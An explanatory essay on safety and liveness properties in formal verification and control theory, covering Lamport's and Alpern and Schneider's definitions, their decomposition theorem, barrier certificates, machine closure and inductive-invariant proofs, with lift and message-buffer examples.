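# Safety properties in formal methods and control theory, and what AI alignment borrows from them

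## Where the technical meaning of "safe" comes from

In computer science and control theory, a safety property is a requirement that a specified event never happens in any run of a system. The event might be a program stopping with a wrong answer, or a walking robot missing its foothold. Proving the property means showing mathematically that the event happens in no run of the modelled system, including runs nobody has tried. Computer scientists have used the term since 1977, and control engineers have applied their own version of the idea to cars, quadrotors and robots. People who work on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, usually mean something much broader by "safety", though some hope to borrow the mathematics.

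### Programs that run at the same time

The term comes from the computer scientist Leslie Lamport, who began writing multiprocess algorithms in 1973. In a multiprocess program, several processes run concurrently and share data, and the order of their steps can differ between runs. Suppose two processes each add one to a shared counter in two steps, first reading the current value and then writing back that value plus one. The four steps can occur in six orders. In two of these, one process finishes before the other starts, and the counter rises by two as it should. In the other four, both processes read the old value before either writes, and one of the additions is lost. With ten steps in each process, there are 184,756 possible orders, and adding a third process of ten steps raises the number above five trillion.

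In *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (1977), Lamport concluded that such programs cannot be tested exhaustively, and that one nobody has proved correct "will probably have subtle errors". In a later note on the paper, Lamport recalls dashing off a solution to the mutual exclusion problem (keeping two processes from entering a critical stretch of code at the same time) and soon getting back a referee's report that pointed out an error. The correct solution that followed was the bakery algorithm, in which each process takes a number and the lowest number goes first. Lamport then spent considerable time trying to keep those numbers within a finite range, but every attempt failed because the possible runs were too varied to work through by hand, just as they were too varied to test.

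Floyd (1967), in *Assigning Meanings to Programs*, had already given a method for programs with a single process. Floyd represented a program as a flowchart, attached a proposition to each connection, and showed how to prove two kinds of result. The first, partial correctness, means that if the starting values satisfy one relation, the values on completion satisfy another. For example, Floyd proved that a program for adding up a list of numbers produces the right sum if it stops. A program that loops forever also satisfies partial correctness, because it never delivers a wrong answer. Floyd therefore proved termination separately, by finding a quantity that every step decreases and that cannot decrease indefinitely, such as the number of steps left.

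Both of Floyd's notions are about how a run ends, but few multiprocess algorithms are supposed to end. In the first example in the 1977 paper, one process, the producer, puts messages into a buffer that holds a limited number of them, and another, the consumer, takes them out. The two run indefinitely, so there is no final answer to check. One can still require that the producer never puts a message into a full buffer and that the consumer never takes one from an empty buffer. One can also require that messages keep passing through the buffer.

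In 1977, Lamport generalised Floyd's partial correctness and termination to fit such cases. He defined a safety property as a statement that something will not happen, and a liveness property as a statement that something must happen. Partial correctness (the program does not stop with the wrong output) and the rule about full and empty buffers are both safety properties. Termination and the requirement that messages keep flowing are both liveness properties.

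That definition does not use the word "bad". Later accounts usually summarize safety as "nothing bad happens", which is easy to remember but suggests a judgement of harm that the concept does not contain. A safety property can exclude any event, dangerous or trivial. In *A Retrospective of Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, Lamport (2024) uses even more neutral terms, saying that safety concerns what a program is allowed to do and liveness concerns what it must eventually do. Safety was first defined exactly in 1984, and liveness in 1985.

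Lamport took the terms "safety" and "liveness" from Petri nets, where they have different meanings. A Petri net is a diagram of concurrent activities in which places hold tokens and transitions can move them when the right places are filled. TU Dortmund's *Liveness* defines a net as safe if no place can ever hold more than one token, and as live if, whatever has happened so far, every transition can still become enabled again by some course of events. Petri-net safety is one particular safety property in Lamport's sense. Petri-net liveness, however, concerns what remains possible, while Lamport's liveness concerns what does occur in each run. A transition could remain possible forever without occurring, and looking at one run would not reveal whether it had been possible.

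Most of Lamport's 1977 paper explains how to carry out the proofs, and little of it is about safety and liveness themselves. Lamport wrote the programs as flowcharts just as flowcharts were going out of fashion, and by his own account the paper was forgotten for about ten years while people read the similar work of Susan Owicki and David Gries. When people began reading it again, the names "safety" and "liveness" influenced software engineers more than anything else in the paper.

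### The vocabulary, with a lift as the example

Suppose a building with three floors has a lift. The car is at floor 1, 2 or 3, or between 1 and 2, or between 2 and 3, and its doors are either open or closed. A **state** is a complete description of the modelled system at one moment. Here it consists of the car's position and whether the doors are open, so the lift has ten states. In two of them, the doors are open while the car is between floors.

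An **execution**, or trace, is one run of the system, written as a sequence of states. Lamport's *A Formal Basis for the Specification of Concurrent Systems* calls this a "behavior" and allows the sequence to be finite or infinite. In one execution of the lift, the car is at floor 1 with the doors open, then at floor 1 with the doors closed, then between floors 1 and 2, then at floor 2 with the doors closed, and finally at floor 2 with the doors open.

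A **property** is a set of executions, and a system has the property if all its executions are in the set. The rule that the doors never open between floors corresponds to the set of all executions in which neither of the two forbidden states appears. A lift therefore lacks the property if even one possible run in a billion breaks the rule, so a billion runs without an incident do not prove that the lift has it.

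Suppose the owner also wants every call to be answered eventually. The ten states cannot express this requirement because they do not record which floors have called. Adding a call button for each floor, either lit or unlit, raises the number of states to eighty. The requirement can then be stated as a liveness property: whenever a button is lit, the car later stands at that floor with its doors open. The choice of variables determines which requirements can be stated. For example, the eighty states do not record whether a passenger's hand is between the doors, so no property of the model can depend on it.

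The **specification** is the formal statement of what the system must or must not do, in this case the door rule and the call rule. It needs both, because a lift that stands at floor 1 forever with its doors shut obeys the door rule without ever answering a call. The programmer and writer Hillel Wayne observes in *Safety and Liveness* that most properties people want from a system are safety properties, but that without some liveness there would be no reason to have the system.

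The lift also needs a description, and Lamport's retrospective gives a general way to write one, called a state machine. It lists the possible states, the states in which the system may start, and the states that may follow each state. A final formula specifies which steps must eventually happen. From "floor 1, doors closed", the lift may move to "floor 1, doors open" or "between 1 and 2, doors closed", but not to "between 1 and 2, doors open". This helps explain why Lamport came to describe safety as what a program is allowed to do. The starting states and permitted steps define everything the system may do, and only the final formula requires it to do anything.

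So far we have treated the lift as a single object, but its controller is a program that only issues commands. How the car responds depends on motors, brakes and cables, and when the buttons light up depends on the passengers. The **environment model** is the mathematical description of how the world responds to the system. Suppose it includes the assumption that the car halts immediately on command. Then a controller that opens the doors only after halting the car at a floor can be proved to have the door property. If the real brake is worn, however, the car may creep half a metre with its doors open. The proof is still valid, but it relies on an incorrect description of the brake.

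Even a proof about pure software rests on assumptions of this kind. For the buffer example, Lamport assumed that reading or setting a shared variable is indivisible. He assumed much less for the bakery algorithm, where a process that reads a variable while another is writing it may get any whole number. The weaker assumption made the proof harder, but the result holds on a wider range of machines.

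Engineers who work on accidents have long made this point about surroundings. Rushby (1993), in *Critical System Properties*, a survey of how different engineering communities treat systems whose failure could be serious, notes that no useful system operates in isolation and that its environment may be a source of faults. Peter Ladkin (2017), in *"Safe" and "Unsafe" Languages*, a post to a mailing list on system safety, accepts the phrase "safety property" but objects to computer scientists calling a program "safe" when they mean that it meets its specification. Ladkin calls that reliability, whereas safety in the engineer's sense depends partly on where the program runs. Nancy Leveson (2026), in *Safety-III*, illustrates the difference with a gun that fires whenever someone pulls the trigger. The gun is equally reliable in an empty desert and in a crowded shopping mall, but firing it is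 safe only in the desert.

A formal method can account for some of this context if someone includes it in the environment model, which can represent bystanders as well as brakes. The engineers are therefore right to object when someone takes "the program has this safety property" to mean "the program is safe", but their complaint doesn't show any error in the mathematics.

### The same idea in control theory

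Control theory deals with systems whose state changes continuously, such as the temperature of a room or the position and speed of a car. Differential equations describe these systems by giving the rate of change of each quantity in every state. The counterpart to Lamport's question here is whether a set of states is **forward invariant**, meaning that the system never leaves the set once inside it.

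In 1942, the Japanese mathematician Mitio Nagumo gave a condition for whether a system that starts in a set will stay in it. *Characterizing Positively Invariant Sets* (Ghorbal and Sogokon, 2020) credits him with the first necessary and sufficient condition for closed sets (sets that include their own boundary) that doesn't require solving the system's equations. At every point on the boundary, the direction of motion must point into the set or run along its edge. Suppose a room should stay between 18 and 22 degrees. At exactly 22 the temperature must be steady or falling, and at exactly 18 it must be steady or rising. Its behavior at 20 doesn't matter, because the temperature can't leave the range without passing through 18 or 22.

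Several mathematicians later rediscovered the theorem, including Jean-Michel Bony and Haïm Brezis around 1970. Ghorbal and Sogokon point out that it characterises invariant sets but gives no effective way to compute whether a given set is invariant. The theorem also concerns systems without a controller. Viability theory, a later branch of mathematics, extended the work to systems with one, studying which sets a suitable choice of control can make invariant.

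The two histories met in the study of hybrid systems, in which software controls a physical process, as in the lift. In *Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems Using Barrier Certificates* (2004), Prajna and Jadbabaie wrote that the methods for verifying purely discrete and purely continuous systems were mature but inadequate for systems that combine the two. They proposed searching for a barrier certificate, a function that assigns a number to each state. The number is positive throughout the unsafe region and zero or negative wherever the system can start. Wherever it equals zero, the system's motion must not increase it. These conditions guarantee that no run can cross from the starting states to the unsafe ones, and checking them doesn't require calculating the runs. For systems described by polynomials, a computer can search for such a function.

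Prajna and Jadbabaie called a system safe if no run from the permitted starting states enters an unsafe region. This is Lamport's "something will not happen" in continuous form. Ghorbal and Sogokon connect the two fields' proof methods by treating a forward invariant set as the analogue of an inductive invariant in computer science, a statement that is true at the start and that every step preserves.

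In their survey *Control Barrier Functions* (2019), Ames, Coogan and colleagues trace the notion of safety to Lamport's 1977 paper in computer science and match its terms to those of control theory. Invariance is an example of safety, since a system that stays inside a set never reaches the bad states outside it. Asymptotic stability, a system's tendency to settle at a resting point, is an example of liveness. They argue that control theory has given safety much less attention than liveness because so much of its effort has gone into stability. To address this, they propose the control barrier function, a tool for keeping a system inside a chosen set, which they expect the spread of autonomous machines to make necessary.

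The match is closer for safety than for liveness, because asymptotic stability also requires a system that starts near its resting point to stay near it, which is itself a requirement that something not happen. Control theorists took from computer science a name for the safety requirement and a reason to treat it separately from stability, but not the mathematics of invariance, which Nagumo had worked out 35 years before Lamport's 1977 paper.

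"Safe" has three uses that are easy to confuse. In the formal use, a system is safe with respect to a stated event if no execution of the modelled system contains that event. To safety engineers, by Leveson's definition, safety means freedom from losses that the people concerned find unacceptable. "AI safety" is broader still and covers most efforts to keep AI systems from doing harm, whether or not anyone has written down what the harm would be.

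## How safety and liveness properties are defined

In 1977 Lamport described a safety property as one stating that something will not happen, and a liveness property as one stating that something must happen. Some requirements are hard to classify this way. "Every request gets an answer within ten seconds" requires an answer, but it also forbids ten seconds from passing without one. Classifying such requirements takes definitions that don't depend on wording. Lamport gave one for safety in 1984. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) gave one for liveness, a slightly different one for safety, and a theorem connecting the two.

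### The two definitions

Alpern and Schneider treat every execution as an infinite sequence of states. If a program stops, its final state repeats forever. A property may include sequences that no real machine could produce, such as one in which the lift is at floor 1 in one state and floor 3 in the next. This separates the question of what sort of requirement something is from whether a particular system meets it.

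Write σ for an infinite sequence of states and σᵢ for its first i states. Write α for any finite sequence, and αβ for α followed by an infinite sequence β. Then P is a safety property if and only if:

for every σ, if σ ∉ P, then there is an i ≥ 0 such that σᵢβ ∉ P for every β.

P is a safety property if every sequence that violates it has a finite beginning, called a **bad prefix**, that no continuation can fix. Alpern and Schneider call the bad thing "irremediable" because, if some continuation could make up for it, the property would not require that it never happen.

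P is a liveness property if and only if:

for every α, there is a β such that αβ ∈ P.

In words, whatever has happened so far, some continuation satisfies P. A liveness property therefore has no bad prefixes at all.

*Recognizing safety and liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1987) uses an equivalent positive definition of safety, in which a sequence satisfies a safety property exactly when each of its finite prefixes can be extended to a sequence that satisfies the property. *Safety, Liveness, and Fairness* (Lamport, 2019) adds that every violating sequence has a shortest violating prefix, so one can identify the step, or the initial state, at which the violation occurred.

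Lamport's own definition differs in that he judges a finite sequence by imagining that the system halts there, so that the last state repeats forever. A safety property is then one that holds of an execution exactly when it holds of every finite prefix. Alpern and Schneider count the rule "the value of x differs in any two successive states" as a safety property, since two equal values in a row make a bad prefix, but Lamport's definition rules it out because halting at any point would violate it. Lamport excludes such rules on principle, since a repeated state represents only time passing while nothing in the model changes. The two definitions are equivalent for the remaining properties.

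### Trying the definitions on examples

Any sequence of states that violates mutual exclusion contains a first state in which two processes are in their critical sections. The part of the sequence up to and including that state is a bad prefix, because every continuation of it also violates mutual exclusion. Mutual exclusion is therefore a safety property.

Some safety properties depend on the order of past events, so they cannot be checked one state at a time. In "first come, first served", for example, the bad thing is serving a request while an earlier one is still waiting. Lamport (2025), in *A Science of Concurrent Programs*, gives a simpler example, the rule that x must equal 1 before it can equal 2. Whether a state in which x equals 2 violates the rule depends on what came before. Adding a variable that records whether x has ever been 1 turns this into a rule about single states, namely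 that x never equals 2 while the variable reads "no". Lamport shows that any safety property that a mathematical formula can describe can be converted in this way. Methods that only keep a system out of forbidden states can therefore also enforce rules about order, provided that the state includes enough history.

Termination is a liveness property because any finite sequence of states can be extended to one that terminates, by appending a state in which the program has finished and repeating that state forever. A sequence that runs on without finishing violates termination, but it has no bad prefix, so someone who has watched a program run for a year can't tell from that alone whether it will stop. They might know from the code that it loops forever, but as Lamport points out in his online tutorial on liveness, they would then be relying on knowledge of the algorithm and not on the execution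 they have seen.

Starvation freedom requires that a process keeps making progress, which formally means that it makes progress infinitely often. This too is a liveness property, because any finite beginning can be continued so that the process makes progress infinitely often. The "good thing" here is an infinite collection of events, so it is not complete at any moment. Alpern and Schneider regard this as a fundamental difference between good things and bad things, since a bad thing must happen at an identifiable point.

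An "until" requirement combines a safety property and a liveness property, and is itself neither. Suppose a lift's doors must stay closed until the car reaches floor 3, and the car must reach floor 3. The safety part is that the doors don't open before the car reaches floor 3, and the liveness part is that the car eventually gets there. The whole requirement isn't a liveness property, because if the doors open at floor 1 on the way, no continuation can satisfy it. It isn't a safety property either, because it fails if the car stays at floor 1 forever with its doors closed, yet every finite beginning of that execution could be continued in a way that satisfies it. Total correctness, the requirement that a program stops with the right answer, splits in the same way into partial correctness and termination.

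The set of all sequences is the only property that is both a safety property and a liveness property. A safety property can be violated only through a bad prefix, and a liveness property has no bad prefixes, so no sequence can violate a property that is both.

### Every property is a safety property and a liveness property combined

Alpern and Schneider proved that every property, like "until", is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. A property here is a set of executions, so the theorem does not cover requirements that compare one execution with another.

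The proof relies on two ideas from topology, the branch of mathematics that studies nearness. Lamport's book presents them using distances between executions. Two executions that share exactly their first n states are at distance 1/(n + 1), so the longer they agree, the closer they are. Executions that differ from the start are at distance 1, and executions that first differ after 99 states are at distance 1/100.

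An execution touches a set P if P contains executions arbitrarily close to it, meaning that every finite beginning of the execution is also the beginning of some member of P. The closure of P, written C(P), is the set of all executions that touch P. It contains P, since every member of P touches P, and it may contain more. Similarly, the closure of a disc without its rim is the disc together with its rim, because every point on the rim has points of the disc arbitrarily close to it.

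A set is closed if it equals its own closure, as a disc with its rim does. A set is dense if its closure is the whole space. For example, the numbers with finitely many decimal places are dense in the real numbers, because they come arbitrarily close to every real number.

Safety properties are exactly the closed sets. The closure of a property P contains every execution whose finite beginnings are each shared by some member of P. P is therefore closed exactly when every execution outside P has a finite beginning that no member of P shares. Such a beginning is a bad prefix, so this is the same condition that defines a safety property. Liveness properties are exactly the dense sets, because the closure of P contains every execution exactly when every finite beginning can continue to a member of P.

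Alpern and Schneider's proof is by contradiction. *A Lattice-Theoretic Characterization of Safety and Liveness* (Manolios and Trefler, 2003) constructs the two parts directly from the closure. For executions, the argument has four steps.

1. Take C(P) as the safety part. To see that it is a safety property, consider an execution outside C(P). It has a finite beginning that no member of P shares. Any other execution with the same beginning also fails to touch P, so it too is outside C(P). The beginning is thus a bad prefix for C(P).
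2. For the liveness part, let L contain every execution that is in P, together with every execution that is not in C(P).
3. L is a liveness property. Take any finite sequence α. If some member of P begins with α, that member is in L. If no member of P begins with α, then every continuation of α is outside C(P), and so is in L. In both cases α has a continuation in L.
4. The intersection of C(P) and L is P. An execution in L is either in P or outside C(P). If it is also in C(P), it must be in P. In the other direction, every member of P is in both C(P) and L.

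Manolios and Trefler use a small example from the computer scientist Martin Rem, which we can restate for the lift. If we record only the car's position, the lift has five states. Let P be the requirement that the car starts at floor 1 and at some time is somewhere else. The closure of P adds the executions that touch P without belonging to it. If the car starts anywhere but floor 1, the first state is a bad prefix, so the execution doesn't touch P. If it starts at floor 1 and later leaves, the execution is already in P. The only other execution is the one in which the car stays at floor 1 forever. It touches P because each of its finite beginnings could have continued with a departure. With this execution added, the safety part is "the car starts at floor 1".

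The liveness part contains the executions in P and those in which the car starts elsewhere. Together these are all the executions in which the car is somewhere other than floor 1 at some time. The theorem's two parts therefore match the two clauses joined by "and", which is where a reader would also have split the sentence.

A computer can split many properties into their safety and liveness parts. Alpern and Schneider's 1987 paper represents a property by a Büchi automaton, a finite diagram of nodes and arrows that reads an execution one state at a time. Some nodes are marked, and the automaton accepts an execution if its path visits marked nodes infinitely often. It rejects an execution if it reaches a state for which it has no arrow to follow, which corresponds to a bad thing happening, or if it keeps going but eventually stops visiting marked nodes, which corresponds to a good thing that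 never comes. To obtain the safety part, we delete every node that can't lead to a marked one and mark all the rest, so that only a missing arrow can cause a rejection.

The same 1985 paper also proves that every property is the intersection of two liveness properties, as long as there are at least two possible states. This makes the first theorem look less special. For a property P and two different states a and b, one liveness property contains P together with all executions that end by repeating a forever, and the other contains P together with all executions that end by repeating b forever. Both are liveness properties because any finite beginning can continue with endless repetitions of a or b. No execution ends in both ways, so only the members of P satisfy both. Even mutual exclusion is therefore the intersection of two liveness properties, though this would be an unnatural way to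 specify it.

The first theorem is useful mainly for the safety part it produces, C(P). Lamport proves in his book that C(P) is the strongest safety property that P implies, so it excludes every behavior that violates P at a finite point. Separating safety from liveness is also useful in practice because the two parts call for different methods of proof.

The theorem has since been extended beyond requirements that an execution either meets or fails. In *Quantitative safety and liveness*, Henzinger, Mazzocchi and Sarac (2023) study properties that assign each execution a value, such as its average response time. Mazzocchi (2023) states the corresponding result, that each such property can be split into a safety property and a liveness property so that the value of any execution is the smaller of the two values they assign it.

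### Whether the definitions are the right ones

Alpern and Schneider considered two definitions of liveness stricter than their own. One was absolute liveness, proposed by A. P. Sistla, which requires that every execution that satisfies the property still satisfies it after any finite sequence is added to the front. This definition excludes "every request is eventually answered". An execution with no requests and no answers satisfies that property, but if a single request is added to the front, that request is never answered.

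Uniform liveness requires a single continuation that satisfies the property after every finite beginning. Alpern and Schneider's counterexample requires B to eventually become true for good if A holds at the start, and false for good otherwise. Something must eventually happen in either case, so they think this should count as liveness, but it fails the uniform definition because no single continuation satisfies the requirement for both kinds of start.

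They also argue that no definition of liveness could be more permissive than theirs. If a property is not live in their sense, some finite beginning of an execution has no acceptable continuation. That beginning is a bad thing that the property forbids, so the property is at least partly a safety property.

These arguments rest on intuition about what ought to count. Alpern and Schneider write that it seems "naive to hope for a proof" that a formal definition of liveness or safety is correct, because good things and bad things are not well-defined concepts. They instead offer the simplicity of the topology as a sign that the distinction is fundamental. In that topology, safety properties are the closed sets and liveness properties are the dense sets. Plotkin, who had proposed the topological description, remained unhappy with their definition of liveness because the conjunction of two liveness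 properties may not be a liveness property. For example, "eventually x is 0 for good" and "eventually x is 1 for good" are both liveness properties, but no execution satisfies both.

I think there is good evidence for using these definitions to sort requirements by how an execution can violate them, but that evidence doesn't show which requirements are worth having.

### "Bad" and "irremediable"

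In both Lamport's 1977 wording and the formal definition, the "bad thing" that a safety property excludes is whatever the specification forbids, whether or not it is harmful. For example, "the fire alarm never sounds" is a safety property, and its bad thing is the alarm sounding, even when the building is on fire. The "good thing" in a liveness property need not be desirable either. In the liveness property "the building eventually burns down", it is the building burning down.

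"Irremediable" is also defined relative to the specification, and means that nothing the system does later can undo the violation. If the lift's doors open between floors for one second and then close without hurting anyone, the whole execution still violates the rule that the doors never open between floors. Damage can be permanent without violating the specification, as when each trip wears the cable a little but the door rule still holds.

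The same event can irreparably violate one requirement and be acceptable under another. If a car must never exceed the speed limit, one second of speeding is a bad prefix. *Safety and Liveness Properties* (2020), an issue of Hillel Wayne's newsletter Computer Things, considers a weaker rule that lets a vehicle exceed the limit for a while but requires it always to come back down. This is a liveness property, so no finite amount of speeding violates it. If the rule instead forbids staying over the limit for too long, it is a safety property again.

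### Systems that do nothing

An algorithm in which no process ever enters its critical section satisfies mutual exclusion, just as a lift that never moves obeys the door rule. Lamport observes that a program that does nothing satisfies most safety properties, and warns that this can hide mistakes. A description of a program may accidentally prevent it from doing anything, and a tool will then report that every safety check has passed. Lamport advises also checking that the program can do what it is meant to do. For mutual exclusion, this means checking that a process can enter its critical section.

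Wayne's newsletter makes a stronger claim, that a system satisfies all safety properties if it just sits there. This is very nearly true when nothing changes unless the system changes it. If at least one execution from a given starting state satisfies a safety property, then so does every finite beginning of that execution, including the starting state alone. Lamport judges a finite sequence by repeating its last state forever, so staying in the starting state forever also satisfies the property. Standing still therefore violates a safety property only if every other execution from that state does too.

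However, the argument requires the whole state to stay constant, and a controller often cannot keep it constant. Consider a tank that holds 100 litres and must not overflow. It contains 40 litres, and water flows in by itself at one litre a minute. "The tank never overflows" is a safety property, since the first state in which water spills over the edge completes a bad prefix. If the controller does nothing, the drain stays shut, and the tank fills after an hour and then overflows. An execution in which the level stays at 40 litres forever would satisfy the property, as the argument implies, but the environment model contains no such execution.

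Doing nothing therefore satisfies most safety properties, as Lamport says, rather than all of them, as Wayne says. Whether it satisfies a particular property depends on what the environment does in the meantime as well as on the property itself.

### Adding a deadline

A deadline can turn a liveness property into a safety property. "Every request is eventually answered" is a liveness property, because an answer might always come later. "Every request is answered within ten seconds" is a safety property, provided that the state includes a clock. If a request arrives when the clock reads zero, the first state in which the clock reads more than ten and no answer has come completes a bad prefix, since any later answer is too late. A system that does nothing will violate this property, because the clock advances even when the system doesn't act.

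A requirement that something happen by a deadline is a safety property, however distant the deadline. Lamport's tutorial gives the example of "in less than a billion years". Although no one can wait forever, Lamport argues that liveness is still useful in practice. Proving that a program stops within a given time is hard. Proving that it stops at all is easier, and a program that never stops won't stop in time. Working out why it eventually stops also helps the programmer judge whether it will do so soon enough.

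If time can be divided indefinitely, "an answer arrives before ten" is a safety property only on the assumption that time keeps advancing. Suppose a request stays unanswered while the clock reads 5, then 7.5, then 8.75, and so on, always covering half of the remaining distance to ten. The answer never comes, but the clock never passes ten, and at every point an answer could still have arrived in time. Computer scientists call this a Zeno execution, after the philosopher's paradoxes of motion. By contrast, "the clock never passes ten while the request is unanswered" is a safety property even without the assumption. Henzinger (1992), in *Sooner Is Safer Than Later*, attributes the poor fit between real-time requirements and the usual classification to the built-in assumption that time progresses, which shifts these requirements towards safety.

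Zeno executions can also make a faulty description look correct. Suppose a model requires the system to answer within ten seconds but also to wait at least fifteen seconds before answering. In Lamport's style of description, a deadline limits how far the clock may advance before the answer. The clock can therefore approach ten but never pass it, so no execution misses the deadline. The contradiction appears only when we add the liveness property that time must grow without limit. Once a request has arrived, no execution can then satisfy all the requirements.

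### Machine closure

Even when a safety property and a liveness property are each reasonable, a system that has obeyed the safety property so far may be unable to satisfy the liveness property without violating the safety property. Machine closure rules this out. A safety property S and a liveness property L are machine closed if every finite sequence that satisfies S can be extended to an infinite execution that satisfies both S and L.

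Lamport gives a small counterexample in a mailing-list message, *Safety Liveness Decomposition and Machine Closure*. Let S be the safety property that x starts at 1 or 2 and every step that changes x doubles it. Let L be the requirement that x eventually equals 17. On its own, L is a liveness property, because any finite sequence of values can be extended with 17. But under S, x is always a power of 2, so a system that obeys S can never satisfy L.

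The failure is less obvious when some executions satisfy both. In Lamport's 2019 note, x starts at 1, and each step that changes it multiplies it by a whole number from 2 to 7. The liveness property is that x is odd infinitely often. Multiplying by 3, 5 or 7 keeps x odd, but multiplying by 2, 4 or 6 even once makes x even forever. The liveness property therefore rules out multiplying by 2, 4 or 6, although the rule about steps permits all three. Someone who read only that rule would misunderstand what the system may do.

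*Machine Closure*, an online explanation of the concept, shows the same difficulty on a grid. An agent starts at the bottom left, must eventually reach the top right, and must never enter a forbidden region. If it can move only up or right, some paths lead into a corner under the region, where it has no permitted move even though every step obeyed the safety property. To avoid the corner, the agent would have to know the layout in advance, and a system that chooses each step from local information does not have that knowledge.

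Someone proving a program correct may unknowingly make a liveness assumption that excludes the program's own errors. Lamport's book shows this with a faulty mutual exclusion algorithm in which each of two processes has a flag. To enter its critical section, a process raises its flag and then waits until the other's flag is down. The processes can never both be in their critical sections, but if both raise their flags before either checks the other's, they wait forever.

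If we also assume that whenever a process is able to take a step, it eventually takes one, we require the computer to keep running, but we also rule out some executions that the program allows. For example, when process 0 has raised its flag and is able to enter, process 1 may raise its flag too. Process 0 then gets stuck and never takes the step that the assumption requires, so the assumption excludes every execution in which this happens. We can therefore use it to prove that the algorithm cannot deadlock, even though nothing in the program stops process 1 from raising its flag.

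Lamport fixes this with a weaker assumption, weak fairness, under which a process must eventually take a step if that step stays possible the whole time. When process 1 raises its flag, process 0's step is no longer possible, so weak fairness does not require process 0 to take it. The program's executions then include the deadlock again, and a proof or a tool can find it. Fairness assumptions built this way from a program's own steps are always machine closed with the program's safety part.

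Machine closure depends on how a requirement is divided, and the decomposition theorem gives every requirement a machine-closed division. If a finite sequence begins some member of C(P), then by the definition of closure it also begins some member of P, and that member satisfies both parts. Applying the theorem to a badly divided specification therefore makes its hidden prohibitions explicit in the safety part. For the number that must be odd infinitely often, the safety part becomes "x starts at 1, and every step that changes it multiplies it by 3, 5 or 7". For the number that doubles and must reach 17, no execution satisfies the specification, so the closure is empty and even the sequence of no states is a bad prefix.

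## Proving that a program never reaches a bad state

If the state records enough history, a safety property becomes a rule about single states, and proving it means showing that no execution reaches a state that breaks the rule. One of the two main methods is to find a statement that is true at the start, stays true after every step, and is false in every bad state. The other is to have a computer check every state the program can reach.

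### Inductive invariants

An **invariant** is a statement that is true in every state the program can reach. Checking one directly would mean following every execution, and there are usually far too many, but induction only requires checking single steps. An **inductive invariant** is true at the start, and every step from any state that satisfies it leads to another state that satisfies it. It is therefore true after any number of steps. If it is also false in every bad state, the program never reaches one.

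Suppose a program starts with x = 0 and y = 1, and each step adds y to x. The property x ≥ 0 always holds, because x takes the values 0, 1, 2 and so on, but it is not inductive. The state x = 0, y = −5 satisfies the property, and one step from there gives x = −5. The program never reaches either state, because y is always 1, but an inductive proof can assume only that x ≥ 0 before each step, which doesn't rule out y = −5.

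Adding y ≥ 0 to the claim makes the proof work. The statement "x ≥ 0 and y ≥ 0" is true at the start. Each step adds y to x and doesn't change y, so if both numbers are non-negative before a step, they are non-negative after it. The stronger claim is easier to prove than the weaker one because the proof can assume more about the state before each step.

Checking only the states that the program can reach requires finding out which states those are, which is the original problem. Every true claim that a program never reaches a bad state has an inductive invariant behind it, namely "this state is reachable". But that invariant is no help until someone finds a description of the reachable states, or of some larger set without bad states, that is short enough to reason about. Most of the work in a proof goes into finding such a description.

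In Lamport's view, nobody understands why an algorithm is correct without knowing its inductive invariant. What a program does next depends only on its current state, so it does the right thing because that state is right. The state includes each process's position in its code. Suppose x starts at 0 and two processes each add one to it, in a single indivisible step, and then stop. To prove that x ends at 2, it is not enough to know that x is 0 or 1 before a process's step and 1 or 2 after it. The statement "x equals the number of processes that have stopped", which refers to the positions of both processes, does prove it. If each addition takes two steps, a read and a write, x can end at 1, so no inductive invariant can prove that it ends at 2.

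### The producer and the consumer

Lamport's 1977 proof for the message buffer applies the method to two processes. The buffer holds at most b messages. The producer keeps a counter s of messages sent, and the consumer keeps a counter r of messages received. Each counter goes back to 0 when it reaches k, a fixed number greater than b. According to the counters, the number of messages in the buffer is d = (s − r) mod k.

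The producer waits while d = b. Otherwise it puts a message into the buffer and then advances s. The consumer waits while d = 0. Otherwise it takes a message out and then advances r. If k were equal to b, d would be 0 for a full buffer as well as an empty one, and the producer would never wait.

Let n be the actual number of messages in the buffer. We want to prove that 0 ≤ n ≤ b always holds. This would mean that the producer never adds a message to a full buffer, which would make n equal to b + 1, and that the consumer never takes one from an empty buffer. Like x ≥ 0, this claim is not inductive, because in a state with n = b and d = 0, the producer would pass its test and overfill the buffer. The proof therefore has to relate n to d.

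The buffer holds one more message than the counters indicate when the producer has put in a message but has not yet advanced s, and one fewer when the consumer has taken one out but has not yet advanced r. To allow for this, the proof uses two adjusted counts, p and c. The count p is n − 1 while the producer is between its two actions and n at all other times. The count c is n + 1 while the consumer is between its two actions and n at all other times, so p ≤ n ≤ c.

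The proof attaches an assertion to each point in each process's code:

| Position of the process | Producer's assertion | Consumer's assertion |
|---|---|---|
| About to test d | c ≤ d ≤ b | 0 ≤ d ≤ p |
| Test passed, message not yet moved | c ≤ d < b | 0 < d ≤ p |
| Message moved, counter not yet advanced | c ≤ d + 1 ≤ b | 0 ≤ d − 1 ≤ p |

The inductive invariant is that both processes' current assertions are true. At the start, the values of s, r and n all correspond to an empty buffer, so the first row holds. Each process's own steps must then lead from one true assertion to another. The producer passes its test only if d ≠ b, so d ≤ b becomes d < b. Adding a message to the buffer raises c by one and leaves d unchanged, which gives the third row. Advancing s raises d by one, which restores the first row, since k is greater than b and d therefore cannot wrap around to 0. The consumer's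 steps work in the same way.

These checks treat each process as if it ran alone. But the producer might take a step while the consumer is waiting somewhere in its code and make the consumer's assertion false. The proof must also rule this out, a condition now called interference freedom. All three of the consumer's assertions compare d with p and with 0. The producer's test changes neither d nor p. When the producer puts in a message, n rises by one, but p stays the same because the producer is now between its two actions. When it advances s, d and p both rise by one. The comparisons therefore stay true after every step. A matching argument shows that the consumer never makes the producer's assertions false.

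Whatever the positions of the two processes, the producer's assertion now implies c ≤ b and the consumer's implies 0 ≤ p. Since n lies between p and c, it also lies between 0 and b.

The number of interference checks grows far more slowly than the number of possible orders in which the steps can run. Two processes with ten steps and ten assertions each require 200 checks, because each assertion must be checked against every step of the other process. A third such process raises the number to 600. Many of these checks are trivial, because a step matters only if it can change whether the assertion is true.

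### Searching every reachable state

The second method requires no insight into why the program works. A computer starts with the initial states and repeatedly adds every state the program can reach in one step from those already collected, stopping when a round adds nothing new. It then checks the collection for bad states. One can also work backwards from the bad states, as engineers do for physical systems.

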